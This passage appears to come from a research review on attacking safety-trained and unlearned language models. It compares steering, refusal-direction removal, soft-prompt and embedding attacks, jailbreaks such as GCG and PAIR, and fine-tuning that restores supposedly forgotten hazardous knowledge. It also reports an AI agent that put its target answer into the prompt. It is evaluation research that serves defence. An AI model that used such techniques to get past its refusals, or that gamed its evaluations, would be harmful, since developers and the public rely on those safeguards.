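On five of the seven models, forcing one word stopped refusals about as well as steering did. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Steering changes the activations at the request, which the forced word can't do because it comes later. The two attacks therefore stop refusals through different internal states. No prompt can reproduce the steered states, but that gives a model little protection.

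The last row is the best evidence for separating the two kinds of test. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, cut the one-word attack's success rate to 0%, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Phrase matching tends to overcount successes, so the 0% is reliable, but the 91% could include incoherent or harmless replies.

One failed attack doesn't show that every prompt would fail. Mishra and colleagues report no results for optimised suffixes in this comparison, and the model might be vulnerable to them. The result shows that a model can resist a particular prompt attack while remaining easy to steer, so evaluators should report vulnerability to prompt attacks and to steering separately, as Mishra and colleagues recommend. Experiments are needed to find out whether models that are easier to steer also tend to be easier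 to break with prompts, because this can't be derived from the theorem.

### Soft prompts that resist reading as text

Free vectors at the input, which researchers call soft prompts when they use them to adapt a model to a task, have a similar gap. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the obvious way to read a soft prompt, replacing each vector with the nearest token, can produce almost any text one chooses.

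They optimised soft prompts for five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, and added a term to the loss:

L = L_task + γ · distance(*p*, target text)

Here *p* is the soft prompt, and γ sets how strongly the optimiser keeps *p* near the embeddings of a target text. The 62 target texts were unrelated to the tasks. Some were instructions for other tasks, and others were random sentences or lines of code.

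On GPT-2 Large, the soft prompts generally overlapped with the target text by at least 94% when read as words, and their accuracy was less than 2% below that of unrestricted prompts. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The exception was sorting questions by type, where the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. A target text that correctly described the task worked no better than an irrelevant one. Within the GPT-2 family, the loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest model to 0.2% in the largest.

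Khashabi and colleagues explain this by how vectors round to tokens. Each token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, so infinitely many soft prompts round to the same text. Small differences within a region can grow into large differences in output as the vectors pass through the layers of a deep network. The embedding attacks by Li, Fung and colleagues got past refusals in the same way, using altered vectors that still rounded to the original request.

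Some of the published examples suggest that the vectors were partly readable. Where a prompt differed from its target text, the unexpected word sometimes fitted the task, such as "terrible" in a prompt for rating reviews. But a prompt that reads as harmless can still be harmful. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could present a discriminatory soft prompt for ranking CVs as if it were a fair description of the job. Their result concerns one way of translating vectors into text, and doesn't establish whether quite different text would have the same effect.

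### What soft prompts can and cannot express

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares three ways of controlling a model without changing its weights: ordinary text, soft prompts, and prefix-tuning, which sets the vectors at some added positions in every layer. Each method can do everything the previous one can, and more.

An input vector that need not match any real token (a free vector) can produce many more outputs than a token can. One token chosen from a vocabulary of *V* can make a deterministic model produce at most *V* different outputs. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one free vector can select any of the *V*^*N* possible outputs of length *N*. In LLaMA 7B, the 32,000 tokens produced 24,426 different outputs, while a far from exhaustive search over one free vector found 46,812.

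*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves related limits for real tokens. For some sets of questions, every transformer with fixed weights has at least one set of answers that no prompt of reasonable length can make it give. The paper also proves that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Unless P equals NP, no efficient search can therefore be guaranteed to find a prompt whenever one exists. This is a worst-case result that uses transformers built for the proof, so it doesn't mean that jailbreaks are hard to find.

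Freely chosen vectors still have limits. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can't change how an attention head divides its attention among the tokens after it within the same layer. If the head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratios stay the same. For a prefix of one vector *s*, the new output is

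*t*′ = *a* · *W*_V *s* + (1 − *a*) · *t*

where *t* is the old output, *a* is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and *W*_V is the matrix that produces values. The prefix can pull the output towards a fixed vector, but the text determines only how far.

Petrov and colleagues tested what a prefix can change in tiny transformers. They took a model trained to sort numbers in ascending order and tried to make it sort them in descending order. Fine-tuning all its weights gave 85% accuracy. A one-vector prefix gave 0%, because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to do. A one-vector prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. A longer prefix taught a deeper model to sort and then add one, a combination of skills it already had, with 93% accuracy. On an unfamiliar task, counting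 how often each number appeared, a prefix reached 1% accuracy, while a small change to the weights with as many adjustable numbers reached 92%.

The limit on attention is strict only within one layer, because a prefix at a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values of the layers above it (*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2026). This may explain why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes can change attention patterns significantly in real models. The paper concluded that prefix-tuning's poor performance must have another cause. With suitable weights, the limit can disappear. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reviews a proof that, given the right prefix, some frozen models can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences.

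Models that weren't built for the purpose seem to be less flexible. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no soft prompt, however long, can make a fixed single-layer transformer memorise certain small datasets. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict tosses of coins with any bias. Soft prompts improved its predictions on new problems, but couldn't make them optimal when the coin was always one of the same two.

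Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts can select and combine skills but not create them, a successful adversarial prompt indicates that safety training masked a harmful skill without removing it. The toy experiments support the premise, but the researchers say it's unclear how far it extends to large models, which can learn far more complex behaviour from their training data. Their proof is for prefixes, whereas GCG and most embedding attacks place the optimised part after the request. A suffix's activations depend on the request before it, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes suffixes more powerful.

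## What a successful attack shows about hidden knowledge

Petrov and colleagues' claim that a successful adversarial prompt exposes a skill masked by safety training is one version of a common inference:

1. The model refuses a request.
2. An attacker changes the prompt, the embeddings or the activations.
3. The model answers.
4. Therefore the model could have answered all along, and safety training had only stopped it from doing so.

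A refusal is weak evidence of whether a model can do a task. A model trained to refuse questions about locks will refuse whether or not it knows how locks work. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in security testing, where a model can fail a task because it refuses or because it can't do it. When an attack does produce an answer, what we can conclude about the model's knowledge depends on whether the answer is correct and where it came from. An attack elicits knowledge if it draws out what the model already knew. If the attack itself supplies the answer, which is called answer injection, the reply is almost no evidence of what the model knew before.

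### When the attack supplies the answer

In *Claudini*, an AI agent injected the answer by putting its random target in the prompt for the model to repeat. This is easy to spot because the prompt is readable, but a free vector could inject the answer without anyone noticing.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text one vector can carry. They placed a vector before a text, kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector to make the model predict each next token correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to predict 1,568 tokens with more than 99% accuracy. The model received the correct preceding text at every step, which made the task easier than generating the whole passage from the vector alone.

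Memorised training data doesn't explain this result. The limit was the same for old books and for fan fiction published after the model's release, and one vector could also carry 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Random words are harder because the model can't predict any of them from context. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about the same amount each time, between 4,500 and 4,900 bits.

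A detailed answer to a harmful question would easily fit in a vector. If an attacker optimises a vector until the model outputs one particular answer, this may show only that the model can decode the vector.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack can make a model give answers it never learned. The paper used a dataset of questions about invented authors. Llama 2 came out before the dataset existed, so it couldn't have known the answers. The attack needed an average of 3.07 free vectors to make Llama 2 produce them, compared with 2.95 for a copy fine-tuned on the dataset. A single vector could also produce random strings of 150 characters. In every case the attacker had to know the exact output in advance, because the attack optimised the vectors to produce it.

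Most jailbreaks use a suffix chosen only to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. Useful information can then enter the suffix from the request, the target opening, the model's own weights (through the gradient) and any judge used to choose the best attempt. If the reply contains correct details that the attacker and the judge didn't provide, those details must have come from the model.

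Text can also inject much less information. Kuratov and colleagues' figures imply that ordinary prose contains roughly 3 bits per token that the model can't predict. A 20-token suffix can carry 299 bits, so even with perfect efficiency it could supply only about 100 tokens of an answer, and real suffixes are probably far less efficient.

### Controls that separate the two

| Control | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
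|---|---|---|
| A target that doesn't contain the answer | Copying the answer from the loss | A judge that knows the answer and selects among many replies |
| One perturbation for many requests | A separate hidden answer for each request | A store of all the answers used in the optimisation |
| Held-out questions | Memorising those answers | New questions that depend on the same facts |
| The same attack on a model that never had the knowledge | Answers that the attack or the judge supplies | Other differences between the two models |

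A judge who picks out the correct answers can make guesses look like knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses among four options. If the attacker collects 20 independent guesses and counts the question as answered when any of them is right, the model will pass 99.7% of the time.

Using one perturbation for many requests isn't enough without held-out questions, because the perturbation itself could contain the answers. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, enough for dozens of short answers. The universal embedding-space attacks by Schwinn and colleagues meet the first three conditions, since their targets were only the openings of replies and they worked on unseen requests. This is good evidence that the content of the replies came from the models, though not that it was correct.

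Removing the refusal direction is an even cleaner test. Researchers find the direction without using any answers and make the same change for every request, so the edit can't contain the details of a particular answer.

The most informative control is a model that never had the knowledge. If an attack gets correct answers to 80% of questions from both the model under study and the control, its success is no evidence of hidden knowledge. If it gets only 10% from the control, each correct answer is eight times as likely from a model with the knowledge as from one without it. This control is expensive because it requires training a comparable model without the relevant data. Chen and colleagues avoided the cost by using facts invented after the model's release.

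### Compliance and competence

Even if the model supplied the answer itself, the answer may be wrong. This is hard to check with harmful questions, because grading a weapon design takes expertise and there is usually no version of the model without safety training to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

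They made Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology questions, either through a system prompt or by fine-tuning them on refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They then applied jailbreaks and measured the "jailbreak tax":

tax = (*A*_original − *A*_jailbroken) / *A*_original

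Here *A*_original is the model's accuracy before refusal training, and *A*_jailbroken is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack. Excluding refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the attack works.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. Under PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, the tax (the share of original accuracy lost) was as high as 91%, so the jailbroken model correctly solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. Countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning the model to answer again reduced it only slightly. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. On the reworded problems, PAIR got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while the attacks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

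A wrong answer after a jailbreak is poor evidence that safety training removed the knowledge. The same Llama model could solve the problems under a gentler attack, so PAIR must have caused most of the errors. The researchers also already knew that their models could do maths, and had used fairly light methods to teach most of them to refuse it. Their results show how attacks affect an ability that is present, but not whether a developer's full safety training leaves dangerous knowledge intact.

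Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models with multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. GCG suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any of the models, presumably because they leave the question readable.

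Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from scale in Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and the stronger Claude models were better at decoding it. Performance also fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on one that mainly required recall, though five tests are too few to establish this pattern.

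Zhu and colleagues compared a jailbroken model's answers with the same model's answers to the same questions without a jailbreak. This measures how much a jailbreak interferes with an answer, using ordinary science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The experiment gives developers good reason not to assume that jailbroken answers will be useless, but it doesn't directly show that a jailbreak reveals knowledge the model would otherwise withhold.

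Isaac and Gervais measured both compliance and competence in three small Qwen 2.5 models, using 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for misuse.

| Change to the model | Security tasks refused | Security score (0 to 1) | Compliance with misuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.46 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 47% |
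| Four refusal directions removed | 9% | 0.51 | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 13% |

Removing the refusal direction made the models comply with nearly half the misuse requests but barely improved their security work, partly because they had refused only 17% of the security tasks before the edit. Removing a random direction did almost as well on those tasks. In an earlier test on fewer prompts, the same kind of edit to the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models.

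Fine-tuning on 240 security examples raised the score to 0.87. The model may already have had the skill, or fine-tuning may have taught it something new, such as what kind of answer the scoring rules reward. On four repair tasks where the researchers ran the resulting code, the number that passed rose only from one to two. Isaac and Gervais propose a rule that fits these results: if refusals fall and task success doesn't change, the only justified claim is that refusals fell.

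### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Experiments in which researchers control what a model learns give better evidence of hidden skills. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned them to do something else. They define a model as having a capability if a linear function of the activations at some layer gives the right output for every input in some domain, even when the model's reply is wrong.

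In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and was then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right on these strings by counting *a* as before and adding one. For "ababb", it would count two *a*s and correctly answer three. For "abbbb", which breaks the pattern, it would answer two when the right answer is four. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper because it changes the output while leaving the old capability in place.

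Several tests supported this account. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. A linear classifier could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. Retraining on the original task restored the skill after 100 to 3,000 updates, depending on the setup. A control model that had learned only to count *b* took about 4,500.

The control matters because a model can also learn a simple skill quickly from scratch. Jain and colleagues also included a control in a more realistic experiment, with language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, two of the six fine-tuned versions wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 updates, the rates were 56% and 44% for these two and 31%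 for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, so these gaps amount to only two to four stories. The training loss is more convincing, because for the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the controls never reached.

Higher learning rates changed the models more. In the counting task, they could alter what the model attended to and make the old count harder to read from its activations. Whether fine-tuning produces a wrapper depends on the learning rate and on whether the model can reuse an old skill. The experiments used small models and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning on large models.

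Safety-trained chatbots behave as the wrapper account predicts. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's refusals with six updates. So few updates can hardly have taught the model the content of all its harmful answers, so most of that content must have come from earlier training. But as with other attacks, the speed mainly measures how easily compliance returns, and we would need a separate test to establish whether the answers were any good.

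Later training can also hide safety behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, gave harmful answers to 29% of requests on a standard test. Adding a defensive prompt lowered this to 1%, though accuracy on maths problems fell from 88% to 77%.

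The prompt could have supplied some of the safe behaviour itself, which is the same problem as answer injection. In their other test, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by removing neurons that were important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. The model became clearly safer, while removing random neurons made no difference. The researchers conclude that reasoning training had masked the safety behaviour. However, losing some reasoning ability might also have made the model worse at writing harmful answers, so recovered refusals may not explain the whole drop in the harmful rate.

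### Different histories behind the same refusals

If refusals can hide what a model learned earlier, two models that refuse equally often might still differ internally. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* on three Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples. They used another 1,000 examples to train a second copy to comply with harmful requests, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies refused almost every HarmBench request, with attack success rates of 0.4% or less.

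The researchers then looked for dangerous concepts in the models' activations during refusals. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation partway through the network will affect the final layer and translates the result into a ranked list of tokens. At four points in each reply, they took the top 20 tokens and had a language model mark those that named a concrete harmful goal or a means of achieving it. Tokens that only recognised a danger, or that expressed refusal or protection, went into separate categories.

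The copies with a harmful past had more of these tokens at all three sizes. The average difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 tokens per list, or about one extra dangerous token in every nine or ten lists of 20. The gap was close to zero in the first layer and wider in the middle and later ones. It also varied by subject, and in the largest model it was reversed for cyber abuse and for hate and harassment.

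Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on harmful examples and measured how quickly harmful behaviour returned. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Harmful examples | Success rate, safety training only | Success rate, harmful training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| | 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4B | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| | 1,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% |
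| 7B | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| | 1,000 | 45.8% | 51.5% |

Harmful behaviour came back faster in the copies that had shown it before, most clearly in the 4-billion-parameter model. By 1,000 examples, that model's two copies no longer differed. In the largest model, the difference at 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs.

The copies with no earlier harmful training also changed very quickly. For the largest model, the attack success rate rose from almost zero to 43.3% after 200 examples. Most of its vulnerability must therefore come from something else, such as what it learned in pretraining or how little safety training had changed it.

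The design also leaves some doubt about why the previously exposed copies relearned faster. The later harmful examples apparently came from the 1,000 that those copies had already seen, so the copies may partly have remembered those replies. They had also had more training overall. Training a third copy on 1,000 harmless examples before its safety training would show how much of the effect came from the harmful content.

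### Why a readable concept is not yet a capability

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the word "phishing" appeared in the lists while the model was refusing a request. After 200 harmful examples, the model used the word in a harmful reply to the same request. The connection is suggestive, but the researchers chose their six published cases after seeing the later replies. "Phishing" appeared in 5 of 72 lists for that request, and "credentials", the word in the other main example, appeared in only one.

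A model can represent the idea of phishing without being able to write a convincing phishing message. It may need the idea to refuse, since it has to understand what the request is for. Yang and colleagues' categories are meant to separate these uses, but the language model that judged which category applied saw only the request and a single word. Human reviewers confirmed 107 of 110 words that this judge had rated as concrete hazards, but they checked whether the words were relevant, not what role each word played.

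The difference between the two copies also depends on the lens used to measure it. A simpler lens, which doesn't estimate how later layers will transform the activation, showed no difference in the smallest model and a smaller one in the other two. A single lens shared by both copies showed a larger difference than in the main results. Some of the difference could also come from wording, since each copy was writing its own refusal during the measurement. A refusal that names the danger probably makes related words appear more strongly in the readings than a generic one does.

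*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns more generally about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. To show that a readable concept is part of a usable capability, researchers would need to change the concept's internal representation and see whether the model's answers change. They would also need to test whether the model can complete a task that depends on the concept. Yang and colleagues did neither, so their results are evidence that training leaves internal traces even when the refusals are identical, but only indirect evidence about what the model could do with those traces.

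### Knowledge that a model is supposed to keep

Refusal training is meant to control how a model uses its knowledge, so finding dangerous knowledge in a model that refuses harmful requests doesn't by itself mean that the training failed. Pharmacists have to know which doses are lethal, and we judge them by how they use that knowledge. The repair tasks that Isaac and Gervais used require the same knowledge of software vulnerabilities that helps an attacker. A model that had lost this knowledge would be less useful to defenders and might also be worse at recognising dangerous requests.

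Whether a successful attack counts as a failure depends on what the developer claimed. If the claim was that users can't get harmful answers by sending text, a text jailbreak refutes it if the answers are actually harmful. An attack on the activations doesn't, because users of a hosted model can't carry it out. If the claim was that the model lacks the knowledge, refusals are no evidence for it. An attack refutes this claim only if the answers are correct and controls rule out that the attack itself supplied the knowledge.

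The distinction is less reassuring for developers of open-weight models, because a little fine-tuning removes the refusals. The knowledge that remains in the model then sets the limit on what a determined user can get. To lower that limit, a developer has to filter the knowledge out of the training data or try to make the model forget it.

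## Attacks on models trained to forget or never taught

Unlearning is training meant to delete specific knowledge from a model. Attacking an unlearned model tests a stronger claim than attacking one that has only learned to refuse. If the knowledge is really gone, no change to the prompt or the activations should bring it back. Developers who want to delete knowledge usually start from a finished model, because filtering the training data and retraining from scratch costs far more.

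### How unlearning methods work

Most methods use two collections of text: a forget set on the subject the model should lose, and a retain set on what it should keep. The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Training normally lowers the loss −log *p* of each token, and ascent raises it. This loss has no upper limit, so it can keep growing long after the model has stopped giving the right answer. Pushing it up indefinitely damages weights that the model also uses for other subjects. A variant called gradient difference therefore adds the retain set:

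L = −L_forget + α L_retain

Here α sets how strongly training protects the other knowledge.

Other methods scramble the activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that forget-set text moves the activations at a chosen layer towards a random vector, while activations on retain-set text stay unchanged. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, makes the new activations on the forget set perpendicular to the old ones. For example, an activation of (3, 4) could become (4, −3), which is perpendicular because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The later layers were trained to process (3, 4), so they can extract little from the new vector.

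None of these losses measures whether the weights still hold the facts. Training could satisfy the RMU or rerouting loss by changing a few early layers while leaving the facts intact in later ones, and an attacker would then only have to undo that change. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares six unlearning methods and finds that they tend to fail in one of two ways. Either emphasising keywords in the prompt revives the knowledge, or the unlearning disrupts the processing of the whole prompt and ruins the model.

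Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what real deletion would mean. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance variation in training. Formally, an unlearning procedure *U* removes the answer *Y* from the weights θ if

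I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers attack the model and see what comes back.

### The Harry Potter test

Schwinn and colleagues tried their embedding-space attack on a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and checked each reply for the right keyword. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. Adding the same free vectors to every question raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%.

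| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for each question separately | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Universal | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The attack optimised the vectors only to produce an opening that agreed to answer, and that opening contained none of the keywords. Using more vectors gave worse results, though it should have helped if the vectors had been supplying the answers. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the opening. With universal vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions, the model also answered 28.6% of the rest correctly, so most of the recovered answers must have come from the model.

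The comparison with the original model favors the attack because Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of 20 replies was right, as in their refusal experiments, while the original model's 34.5% is its accuracy in ordinary use. Even when the researchers drew 100 varied replies per question from the unlearned model without using gradients, at least one was right for 27.8% of the questions. Combining this with the attack gave 38.2%, more than the original model scored. The unlearning had evidently made the right answers rare without removing them, much as refusal training can make harmful answers rare.

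The attack can also improve recall in a model that was never trained to forget. Schwinn and colleagues optimised vectors for Llama 3 8B on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book. On 100 new pairs, the word overlap between the model's continuation and the real text rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Some of the gain on the unlearned model may therefore come from better recall in general.

They also tested Llama 2 after it had been fine-tuned on facts about invented authors and then trained to forget them. The attack raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.28 or less to between 0.49 and 0.54. This result is harder to interpret, because a fluent guess about an author's life will share many words with the right answer.

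### Eleven attacks on 65 models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* compares eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The team saved eight versions of the model from each method's training run and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aren't dangerous themselves. Each has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

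Five of the 11 attacks changed only the prompt. They were GCG, AutoPrompt, two automatic searches without gradients and a hand-written prompt. The other six tampered with the model at three levels:

- **Embeddings:** a disturbance, found by gradient descent, to the input vectors of the line that introduces the questions.
- **Activations:** the same kind of disturbance at an early layer.
- **Weights:** deleting the least important weights, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, or fine-tuning on biology papers, either by changing all the weights or by training a small add-on to them.

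The team optimised the prompt, embedding and activation attacks to work on any question, so that they couldn't carry a separate answer for each one. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best version. The last column is a conversation score out of 1.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
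| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise (activations pushed towards noise) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM (imitates a writer without the knowledge) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR (trained against simulated fine-tuning) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
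| PB&J (activation directions projected away) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Rerouting appears to delete knowledge when it is tested only with prompts, because the best of five attacks raised accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.28. Tampering with the model raised it to 0.66. Guessing gives 0.25, and the rerouted model's gain over guessing was 89% of the original model's gain under tampering. TAR was the most resistant method, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance is of little use.

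Fine-tuning on biology was the most effective attack. A single update on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The paper states that 16 updates are enough to undo the best unlearning, although the settings it lists include runs of 25 and 50 updates.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

The team also asked whether developers could use tampering to anticipate a model's vulnerability to untried prompts. Models that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning or fine-tuning on Wikipedia also tended to be more vulnerable to the prompt attacks. The prompt attacks predicted one another much better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Adding tampering results to a set of four predictors improved the forecast of a model's worst result under prompt attacks from *r* = 0.77 to 0.83.

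In a stricter test, which used a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, the correlations were weaker, and only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia remained clearly informative. A parallel experiment used nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Embedding, activation and weight attacks on these models showed no reliable correlation with the five standard prompt attacks. The 65 unlearned models are also weaker evidence than 65 independently trained models would be, because 64 of them come from eight training runs.

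Fine-tuning is more useful as a pessimistic estimate. It did at least as well as the best standard prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attack on 60. But the estimate can be very loose. For rerouting, the estimate was an accuracy of 0.66, while the best standard prompt attack reached 0.28.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

The smallest fine-tuning attacks are unlikely to work by teaching a model biology, though fine-tuning on biology papers may do so. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on a model whose WMDP-Bio score RMU had reduced from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five texts from the retain set brought the score back to 62.4%. Five texts about other subjects can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Bengio and colleagues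 likewise report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse current unlearning techniques.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a cleaner control. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) shows that fine-tuning on harmless public information can "jog" a model's memory of what it had supposedly lost. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two kinds of model on the same Wikipedia text. One kind had learned hazardous biology and then gone through circuit breaking. The other was pretrained on data from which the researchers had filtered out that material. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models didn't improve at all. The Wikipedia text therefore didn't teach this knowledge, and the circuit-breaking models must have still had it.

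Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more fine-tuning without this ambiguity. They take a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Learning when one event happened says nothing about when another did, so any improvement on the test facts must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They measure

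recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after retraining)

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers). This held for dates, general knowledge and a version of the WMDP questions with the overlaps removed. Retraining brought back most of the forgotten facts even when unlearning was so aggressive that the model lost much of its other knowledge.

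The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions and the retrained model scored 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but the retrained model would have recovered only 82% of the original's margin over chance. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion for facts from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU again mostly hid the facts, but for the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so these methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Many unlearning tests teach a model invented facts and then delete them, so they can make unlearning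 look more effective than it is.

Two further checks support the design. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so learning some birthdays did not reveal the others. The researchers also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden, by teaching it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then making it unlearn them while changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%.

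A failure to recover anything would be weaker evidence. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The method also works only for separate facts, and it is hard to see how to divide a skill such as programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### When the test itself leaks

Feng and colleagues show how easily such a test can mislead. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before the invented authors were created, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about them. The questions evidently contained patterns that revealed the right option.

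Feng and colleagues found that prompts can mislead too. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio answers, used GCG to find a prefix for that model, and gave the prefix to a copy that had not seen the answers. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the prefix injected answers, though it might also have helped the copy use what it already knew.

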